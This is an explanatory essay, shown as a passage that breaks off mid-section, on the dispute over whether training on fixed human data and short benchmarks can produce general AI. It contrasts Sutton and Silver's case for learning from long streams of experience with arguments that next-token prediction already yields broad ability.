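# Can fixed datasets and short benchmarks produce general AI? The dispute over long-horizon learning in the world

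## What is in dispute: recorded data, short tasks and learning by acting

Most general-purpose AI systems begin as large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by having the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing and code. Systems built on these models now write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Developers and outside testers have mostly judged them on tasks that a person could finish in minutes.

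Some researchers doubt that fixed datasets and short benchmarks can produce general AI. The best known are Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, and the computer scientist David Silver. They think that an agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal) becomes generally capable by acting in the world over long periods and learning from what happens. Others reply that training on human data has already produced broad ability, or that it is the right place to start before learning by acting. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using the same words differently.

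### Predicting recorded text

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one, and training then adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Training lowers the average negative log probability of the actual tokens:

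L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens and xₜ for the token at position t. Researchers call this average log-perplexity or pretraining loss when they compute it on text the model has not seen, and a lower value is better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". As an invented example, suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then "like" 0.5, then "chocolate" 0.25. The negative logs are 1.61, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.23. If the model gave "chocolate" 0.5 instead, the average would be 1.00.

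With logarithms to base 2, Greene (2026) shows in *Compression and Intelligence*, the same average is the number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, relies heavily on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the other techniques in modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

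The values for real models look misleadingly close together. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These values mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that the test text was OpenAI's own source code, so the numbers do not carry over to other text or to other companies' models.

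The training corpus is static, so nothing the learner does changes what it sees next. Suppose a recorded sentence ends in "chocolate", and the model gives "tea" a 60% probability and "chocolate" 1%. Its weights shift slightly, but the recorded sentence stays the same and the next one is still whatever the author wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." A copy of the whole internet made this morning is also static, as is a log of somebody else's experiments. Next-token prediction on human text is a form of imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce recorded behaviour.

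### Learning by acting

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a game, and picks an action. The environment, which is whatever receives the action, returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent tries to choose actions that maximise its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

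Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Unlike in the loss formula, the agent's choices here help determine which states and rewards come later, and the reward measures how well the agent does rather than how closely it matches what someone once did.

Most RL proceeds in episodes, each a bounded attempt at a task, such as a game of Go or a programming problem, after which the environment resets. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a stream, a continuing sequence of observations, actions and rewards that never resets. They also expect such agents to have richer contact with the environment, rewards grounded in consequences, and reasoning that need not copy human thought. They define RL broadly, as covering adaptation "by any means", including in-context learning, where a model adjusts to what is in its input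 while its weights stay fixed.

Current systems already combine imitation with RL. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, usually includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and then RL. Some of this RL uses people's preferences as the reward, and much of it uses verifiable rewards, which a test suite or proof checker computes. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness, the software around the model, lets the model apply it.

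Post-training can greatly improve a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to RL. Log-perplexity does not capture this gain because it does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning models.

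The impressive results of current models complicate every side's argument. They rarely come from recorded data alone, but most of the reinforcement learning behind them took place in resettable episodes that ended with a checkable answer, which is very different from a stream of experience in the world.

### What makes a task long

People on all sides use "long-horizon" to mean at least three things. The horizon can be the number of actions the agent takes, the time a skilled person would need for the task, or the delay between an action and the reward that depends on it. The published "time horizon" measurements use the second meaning.

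The number of actions in a task can be a poor guide to how long feedback takes. A heating controller acts thousands of times a day and gets feedback within minutes. Somebody planting an olive grove may work for only a few weeks, then wait years to find out whether they picked the right variety. A system that excels at the first kind of task could still be very bad at the second.

The discount factor, γ, relates to horizon in the sense of delay. Suppose an agent acts once a day and a reward of 1 is a year away. With γ at 0.99, discounting shrinks that reward to about 0.03, so the agent has almost no reason to pursue it. With γ at 0.999, the reward is still worth about 0.69. Raising γ makes the agent give more weight to the distant reward, but it doesn't help determine which of the year's actions earned it.

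Benchmarks have mostly used short tasks for practical reasons. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs or environments with a known desired outcome, used to score systems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because they are reproducible, the same for everyone and cheap to run many times. A test that takes a year loses most of these advantages, and the model will be out of date by the time the result arrives.

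### A year of Spanish

Teaching one adult Spanish for a year is an example of a long-horizon task. Silver and Sutton use a version of this in which a user asks for help learning Spanish and the agent's reward comes from the user's exam results.

The text record of teaching Spanish consists of textbooks, lesson transcripts and forum posts. In a transcript, a learner might write "soy cansado", and the teacher replies that it should be "estoy cansado", since tiredness is a passing state. A model trained on this text lowers its loss by making the teacher's reply more probable. With enough examples, it can learn grammar, common mistakes and much of how good teachers respond to them. But it can't affect the learner in the transcript. If the model would have given a worse explanation, no learner is confused by it, and the rest of the transcript stays the same.

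A ten-minute benchmark item might ask the system to correct a paragraph and explain the errors, with a marking scheme that separates good answers from bad ones. But the item ends there, so it cannot show whether a pupil would remember the correction months later, or whether a system that explains grammar well would notice that the pupil is bored and about to quit.

As a stream, the job might be 200 lessons with the same person. The work the agent sets on Monday affects the mistakes it sees on Thursday, and whether the person comes back at all. Exams every few months supply the reward. This reward is grounded because it measures what the teaching led to, whereas an expert's approval of a lesson plan measures only what the expert expects. But four exam marks are very little information for guiding 200 lessons, and the learner may have improved for another reason, such as a new Spanish boyfriend.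 An agent starting from nothing would need an enormous number of pupils and would teach most of them very badly, which is why starting from the textbooks is attractive in practice.

### Three claims of different strength

Critics of training on fixed data do not all make the same claim, and Sutton himself moves between versions.

The boldest claim is that fixed data cannot yield general agency at all. Sutton told Patel that language models have no goal that concerns the world, so there is no right thing for them to say. Patel suggested that imitation might still give a model a good prior, a reasonable set of first guesses for later RL to improve. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior has to be a guess about some truth and that the language-model framework does not define one. In Patel's interpretation of the position, these models cannot learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will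 change that without a new architecture.

In their joint essay, Silver and Sutton make a more moderate ceiling claim, that fixed data can produce human-level ability but nothing beyond it. They grant that imitation can reproduce many human capabilities "to a competent level", but say that in isolation it "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Because their claim is about imitation in isolation, a system that imitates first and then makes discoveries through RL does not refute it, and Silver and Sutton would count such a system as evidence for their side. The same system is much harder to reconcile with Sutton's rejection of the good prior.

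One of their supporting premises, that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", has not held up well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, have since found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. There may still be a ceiling, since getting better at predicting human code is different from surpassing the humans who wrote it, but a slowdown is no longer good evidence for one.

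The mildest version of the argument is that training on human data works but wastes compute that would achieve more if spent on learning from experience. It draws on Sutton's 2019 essay. "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computation. In the interview, Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily bad in principle. But he thinks it has always turned out badly in practice, and he speculated that researchers get psychologically locked into the approach.

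Each claim needs different evidence. A single generally capable agent trained only on fixed data would refute the impossibility claim. Superhuman results from imitation without RL would count against the ceiling claim. Testing the cost claim would require a very expensive experiment that compares, at equal compute, a system that starts from human data with one that does not, on tasks broad enough to matter.

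### Two meanings of "general"

The answer also depends on what "general" means. It can mean breadth, the range of tasks a system can do. Chollet traces this meaning to Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. It can also mean efficiency in learning, or how little practice and built-in knowledge a system needs to pick up a skill it was not prepared for. Chollet prefers this second meaning because, with unlimited training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any given task without making it better at new ones.

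If "general" means broad, training on recorded data has already made a lot of progress toward general AI. Silver and Sutton themselves say that language models have reached "a sweeping level of generality". If it means efficient at learning, breadth is weak evidence, since a model trained on a million Spanish lessons may teach Spanish well because of that preparation rather than because it learns efficiently.

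The efficiency standard favoured the critics for some years, but it is less clear that it still does. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a later version of the test Chollet proposed in 2019. In this version, an agent enters an unfamiliar game and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each level depends on the square of the agent's efficiency relative to a human baseline, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets about a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize, which organises the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Its overall score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests.

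Learning from experience, as Silver and Sutton broadly define it, does not require changing a model's weights. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions and saved what it learned in files.

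The critics have two good replies. First, Chollet's 2019 definition takes into account a system's prior knowledge and earlier experience as well as its practice on the new task, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game and so ignores everything the model absorbed in training. Second, learning the rules of a game is different from improving over a working life. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of the original ARC puzzles, makes the same distinction: "skill acquisition" in Chollet's sense refers to inference within one task, not to continual learning throughout an agent's deployment. A language tutor needs both because it has to assess a new pupil in the first lesson and still be learning about that pupil in the two-hundredth.

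There are three main positions. The experience-first position, led by Sutton and Silver, is that general agents must learn mainly from long streams of their own actions, with human data playing a small part or none. The human-data position is that predicting a large enough record of human work already produces general ability, and that later training mostly makes that ability usable. The human-data-first position is that a system needs imitation to gain knowledge and make reasonable first attempts, because trial and error would otherwise be hopelessly slow, and that RL on longer and longer tasks can then make the system general.

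## The case for learning mainly from experience

In their joint essay of April 2025, Silver and Sutton argue that developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. An agent also needs harder material as it improves, and a static corpus doesn't change. Data from experience improves with the agent. A chess program that plays against itself, for example, always faces an opponent of its own strength. Silver and Sutton expect data of this kind to dwarf human data eventually. They don't expect the same of synthetic data from a fixed procedure, because an improving agent would soon outgrow it.

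### Streams and distant rewards

Silver and Sutton complain that language models carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. They want each agent to learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, so that it can adapt to what has happened and work towards distant goals. For example, a health assistant connected to a wearable device could follow a person's sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjust its advice to the trends. Some steps towards a distant goal bring no benefit at first, or even do some harm, so an agent that considers only the immediate response would never take them.

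A long stream makes it hard to tell which actions earned a reward. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, a method he published in 1988. The agent learns a value function V, which estimates the return it can expect from each state S. After every step it calculates how far off its last estimate was:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

If δ is positive, things are going better than the agent expected, so it raises its estimate for the earlier state and becomes more likely to repeat the action. Sutton told Patel that a founder can learn this way from a start-up that may not pay out for ten years, because progress that makes success look more likely acts as an immediate reward.

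Suppose that, in the year of Spanish lessons, passing the final exam is worth 1 and the tutor values the pupil's current state at 0.60. After a lesson on the subjunctive, the pupil starts using it unprompted, and the estimate rises to 0.70. With γ at 0.999 and no exam that day, δ is 0 + 0.999 × 0.70 − 0.60, or about 0.10, so the lesson gets credit months before the exam. But this only works if the estimates are roughly right. If the tutor wrongly assigns a high value to states in which the pupil laughs a lot, it will learn to tell jokes, and correcting the error may take many exam results.

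Patel also doubted that temporal-difference learning could take in information as fast as a new employee. Sutton replied that an agent learns from all its observations, and that the reward is a small but crucial part of them. A tutoring agent that predicts its pupil's next answer can correct its predictions after every reply, even in a month without an exam.

### Acting on the world and being judged by it

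Silver and Sutton also want agents to do more than exchange text with people. Their agents would run code, use a computer through the same interface as a person, and control instruments such as telescopes and laboratory robots. The camps disagree least about this feature, because developers can give a pretrained model the same tools. Silver and Sutton note that coding models were already learning from the results of running their code.

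Silver and Sutton's account of reward is more contentious. They say a rater prejudges an answer by approving it without seeing what it leads to. But people can also supply grounded rewards, which are based on consequences. Someone who bakes a cake from an agent's recipe and says it tastes good is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging it. Other grounded signals include resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the tensile strength of a new material.

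A general assistant can't maximise just one of these signals, since users want different things. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to turn a user's request into a reward. If somebody asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked, then adjust the mixture when the user is unhappy with the results. The network would need to learn what people mean by "fitter", most obviously from human text. Silver and Sutton say a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous learning.

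### Planning from consequences

Language models that reason step by step do so largely in human language, and often learn how from human examples. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for computation. They also worry that agents will inherit mistakes in human reasoning. An agent trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits. Silver makes a similar point in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, where he imagines releasing a language model in a society that thinks the Earth is flat. Without contact with the real world, he says, the model would keep reproducing that belief even if it kept improving its own code.

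The alternative is a world model, which predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health assistant would predict how each might change the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then choose between them and use the actual measurements to correct the model.

The flat-Earth example understates how much evidence written records contain, because people write down observations as well as conclusions. Aristotle argued for a round Earth partly from the curved shadow it casts on the Moon, and a model trained on descriptions of eclipses would have the same evidence. It might draw the right conclusion, but it couldn't observe something nobody had thought to record.

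### The ceiling on human judgement

Silver and Sutton say that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent can't discover better strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with a move by Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in its 2016 match against the world champion Lee Sedol. Experts commenting on the match were sure that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it later proved key to winning. If experts had trained AlphaGo by approving or rejecting each move, it might have learned not to play this one.

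This is a good argument, but the limit it sets on agents is what raters can recognise, which is often well above what raters can do themselves. Many people who can't write a good joke can recognise one. Silver and Sutton go too far when they later say that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The argument also doesn't apply when a proof checker or a test suite supplies the reward.

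Silver and Sutton's main historical evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped create. AlphaZero received the rules of a game but no examples of human play. It learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used those estimates to look ahead. AlphaZero then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. It became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and Silver and Sutton credit it with new strategies that changed how people play.

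Its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, allows a rough comparison with a system that began from human data. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say that removing human pretraining took the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. If the usual formula holds at such high ratings, a player 1,300 points behind has an expected score of

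1 / (1 + 10^(1300/400)) ≈ 0.0006

or about one win in 1,800 games. Huang and Lin are investors in Silver's new company, and their comparison leaves out another change. As Patel pointed out to Sutton, the later program also had a different architecture, so the absence of human games may not explain the whole gain. The comparison is still awkward for anyone who thinks that human data is always the best start. But AlphaGo had trained on human games before it found move 37, so the move itself shows that a system can begin with imitation and go on to surprise the experts.

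AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, extends the evidence to mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, software that checks each logical step. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated about a thousand proofs for every human one, which fits Silver and Sutton's prediction that most of the data will come from experience. But the result doesn't show how AlphaProof would have done without the human proofs, so it supports starting with human data at least as well as it supports starting from nothing.

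Both programs had unlimited practice in environments with exact rules and an unambiguous reward. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" from closed problems to open-ended reality. Patel also cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned games without knowing their rules, needed separate training for each game. Sutton replied that its designers hadn't been trying to make one agent for all of them, and that a person meets chess and video games as different states of a single world. He then conceded that nobody has good automated methods for making what an agent learns in one state carry over well to another. He meant this as a criticism of all deep learning, but it also applies to the experience-based learning he advocates.

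### Sutton's arguments against starting with mimicry

AlphaZero shows that a system can do without human examples in some games. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton made the more general argument that language models are the wrong place to start. His point about mimicry has these steps:

1. Having a model of the world means being able to predict what will happen, including what will follow from your own actions.
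2. Language models learn to predict what a person would say.
3. Predicting what a person would say is different from predicting what will happen.
4. So language models imitate people who have a model of the world, without having one themselves.

Patel objected that nobody could predict trillions of tokens of human writing without modelling the world it describes. He added that you can ask a language model how a user will respond and get a prediction. Sutton answered that this is not a prediction "in the substantive sense", since the model won't be surprised if the user responds differently and won't change as a result. Patel then pointed out that models do switch approaches within a single piece of reasoning when one fails. Sutton was not persuaded, although his joint essay with Silver counts such in-context adaptation as learning when it responds to feedback from the environment.

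The second step is too narrow. Human text includes weather logs, laboratory results and the moves of chess games, and a transcript of a Spanish lesson records what the learner said after the teacher's correction. A model that predicts such text well is predicting what happened. Sutton is right that during pretraining the model can never test a prediction about the consequences of its own choices, but this is a much smaller deficiency than having no world model.

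Sutton's argument about goals is more ambitious, because he uses it to reject the idea that language models provide a good prior. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that obtains reward. Sutton doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he sees no standard for judging whether a language model's first guess is right or wrong.

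Patel's counterexample was a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL and seemed to have the goal of solving problems correctly. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is a special case. A mathematician can work out what follows from a set of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

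That is a fair warning that success in mathematics doesn't prove a system could, say, run a farm. But it doesn't rule out using imitation to supply a prior. Even if pretraining gives a system no goal, once developers add a reward, the pretrained weights can serve as a guess about which actions will earn it.

Sutton's third argument is based on how animals learn. He says psychologists recognise basic processes of prediction and trial-and-error control in animals, but no basic process of supervised learning, in which the learner receives examples of correct output. For example, nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes. He also thinks human intelligence is mostly animal intelligence, with language as "a small veneer on the surface", so someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a person. He concludes that AI should also be built on prediction and trial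 and error.

Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how culture accumulates. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could reason them all out. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps making small improvements that they pass on. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called this kind of learning a small addition to trial and error. Patel thought it was the part that mattered, because humans can do things other animals can't, such as going to the Moon.

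Sutton makes a better version of the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview with him and his former student. A child who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to find out which movements of the tongue and throat produce the word. Copying a person therefore isn't strictly supervised learning, because the learner sees or hears the result but never receives the muscle commands. A language model doesn't have this problem, because its outputs are tokens and its training text contains exactly the tokens it should produce. Animals may lack supervised learning because the right examples aren't available to them, but that is no reason for a machine to ignore examples it has. Sutton said in the same interview that animals are a source of inspiration and not a constraint.

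### The Bitter Lesson, applied to language models

Sutton's remaining reason for distrusting human data is a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research, which he describes in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is personally satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation for search or learning.

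Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later improved on those methods. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

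Supporters of language models cite the same essay, because pretraining is a simple method that improves with more computation. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton agrees that this makes language models a positive example of the lesson, but he thinks they are also a negative one. The internet is finite, and the world is far bigger than everything people have stored on it, so he expects reliance on human knowledge to eventually limit these systems. He had told Patel that it would be "another instance of the bitter lesson" if systems that learn from experience replaced them.

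"Human knowledge" here can mean rules and features that researchers write by hand, or what a system learns from human data. The systems that failed in Sutton's 2019 essay mostly relied on the first kind, while those that succeeded included speech recognisers trained on huge sets of recorded human speech. If learning from human data counted as building in human knowledge, some of his own examples of success would count as failures. His case against language models therefore needs a further premise, that learned human knowledge eventually becomes an obstacle, as hand-written rules did. His best example of this is the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero.

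Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and doesn't necessarily apply to the next 70 years.

### Is reward enough?

The Bitter Lesson recommends learning but doesn't specify what the agent should learn to do. Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton offered an answer in their 2021 paper "Reward Is Enough", which hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. They argue that even a simple goal demands many skills in a complex enough environment. A squirrel that needs nuts has to see, climb, remember where it buried them and watch other squirrels.

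The best-known published criticism is "Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" (2022), by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. They argue that a scalar reward, which is a single number, can't account for some aspects of intelligence in animals or machines. They favour agents that keep several objectives separate, and they think an agent with a scalar reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

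Part of the difficulty is that a reward that averages two goals can rule out a compromise between them. Suppose a Spanish tutor can choose among three teaching styles, scored for exam results and enjoyment. Drilling scores 9 and 1, games score 1 and 9, and a mixture scores 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the mixture never wins, because it always gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more. A pupil who wants a tolerable amount of both would get the wrong style. A different scalar, such as the lower of the two scores, would pick the mixture, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis. But somebody has to choose that formula, and if the pupil's priorities change, an agent that has kept only the combined number may have to relearn a lot.

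The hypothesis also gives less support to the experience-first position than its title suggests. It concerns what reward could produce, however long that takes. Silver and Sutton note that the environment may include people and that the reward may come from human feedback. A developer could accept all this and still begin with pretraining to save time.

### OaK, Sutton's proposed architecture

Sutton's plan for an agent that learns from experience is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until you reach it. The knowledge is what the agent has learned about where its options lead.

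NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features. Every component learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how much a new example can change it, and the agent learns these step sizes too. Finally, the agent keeps creating abstractions by a five-step process. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby exploring its toys. With a rattle, the steps might go like this:

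1. The agent constructs a feature, a signal computed from its observations and existing features. Here the feature is that the rattle is making a noise.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the feature occur again.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, such as grasping the rattle and shaking it until it sounds.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the state the agent will end up in and the reward it will collect on the way.
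5. It plans with the model, treating the whole option as a single step.

In the standard mathematics of options, planning means estimating the value of a state s from the best available option o:

V(s) = maxₒ [ r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Here, r(s, o) is the expected discounted reward while the option runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in state s′, discounted for the time it takes. An option can last a second or a day, so the agent can plan far ahead in a few steps. Sutton gave Patel the example of a trip from California to Edmonton, which people don't plan one muscle movement at a time. New features can build on old ones, so the agent's abstractions should become more sophisticated as it repeats the loop.

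Much of this doesn't work yet. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), Sutton told the MIT audience that OaK needs reliable continual learning, which researchers have wanted for 40 years. Conventional deep learning can fail catastrophically at this because a network either forgets old skills or loses its ability to learn new ones. "We don't have it yet," he said, giving this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK. Generating good new features from existing ones is another unsolved problem.

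Planning with learned models is also at an early stage, at least for abstract models. Sutton told Sequoia that no system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he granted that someone might find a counterexample. MuZero is one, since it learned a model of each game and used it to search for moves. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers itself, which more fairly describes what OaK would add.

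### Where Silver and Sutton differ

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab in Toronto.

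The two founders, Sutton and Silver, now disagree about how much of the necessary technology exists. In 2025 they jointly wrote that current technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a "sufficiently powerful foundation". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". Silver is betting on scaling up reinforcement learning, the approach that succeeded in games.

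Silver and Sutton also differ over pretraining, and Silver is now the stricter. Huang and Lin describe his plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton now says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. These views are far from what Sutton told Patel in 2025 and much closer to the human-data-first position. The remaining disagreement with that camp is largely about algorithms. Javed doesn't think Oak Lab's methods could simply be applied to an existing language model, because a network has to learn, from the start of its training, how to keep learning.

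Silver also intends his agent to learn in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it". Sutton thinks any simulation is tiny compared with the real world. Javed wants agents to learn from simulators that they build themselves and can correct from experience.

They differ just as much on computing power. Ineffable has a partnership with Google Cloud, while Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. He also expects results from the new algorithms to get worse before they get better, and he thinks this is why the large laboratories, which have products to sell, won't try them.

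## The case that training on human data already gives general ability

Sutton says language models only learn what a person would say next. People who think human data is enough mostly accept that description, but they think he underrates how much a system has to know to predict that well. Human writing touches on almost everything people do, so a model that could predict all of it accurately would have to understand much of what people understand.

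### One objective, thousands of tasks

Wei's *Intuitions on language models* (2024) describes next-word prediction on a large body of text as "massively multi-task learning". His example is the sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___". A good model gives "drink" and "study" high probabilities and "aardvark" almost none, which takes some grammar and some knowledge of American undergraduates. Other sentences require other skills, such as arithmetic to finish "The train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", or knowing when to use "estar" to finish a Spanish teacher's correction. The text already contains these tasks, so nobody has to choose them or write exercises for them.

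The mathematics of the loss makes the argument more precise. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is never negative and zero only when the two match. Once a model has learned the spelling and the clichés, it can lower its loss further only by better matching the probabilities with which people choose their next words, which depend on what the writers knew and what had just happened to them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A reader who has followed the clues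 can predict the next word much better than one who has only absorbed the author's style.

This is why Pachocki thinks the rest of modern AI mostly uses a compressor, meaning a well-trained predictor. He thinks reinforcement learning and tools matter a lot, but mainly because they put that predictor to use. From afar, he writes, AI development might instead look like ordinary software development, with a separate technique for each capability.

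Pachocki's evidence is the order in which abilities appeared. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the loss reached about 0.76 and solutions began appearing one after another in the company's Slack threads. Huxiu also describes an OpenAI study which found that, as pretraining loss falls, models get better at complex reasoning even when they don't write out their steps. This helps Pachocki's case because written-out reasoning is the ability that reinforcement learning has most obviously improved.

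A small change in average loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. As an invented example, suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens, of which ten depend on insight and the rest are routine. A better model raises the probability of each of those ten from 0.05 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 10 × ln(10) / 1,000, or about 0.023, which is barely visible on a graph. But the chance of getting all ten right in one attempt rises from about one in ten trillion to about one in a thousand. With a proof checker and a few thousand attempts, the better model would probably find the proof.

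The same arithmetic makes it risky to infer ability from loss, because a model could gain the same 0.023 by learning how a company's engineers like to name their variables. No one worked out in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, complains in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes. The formula also describes what a perfect predictor would have to match, whereas real models are imperfect and might have lowered their loss mainly with shallow tricks, which researchers can check only by looking inside a model.

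### Othello-GPT

In "Emergent World Representations" (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on about 20 million random legal games of Othello. In this board game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the board or the rules.

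After training, the model's top choice for the next Othello move was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still about 0.02% when the researchers trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

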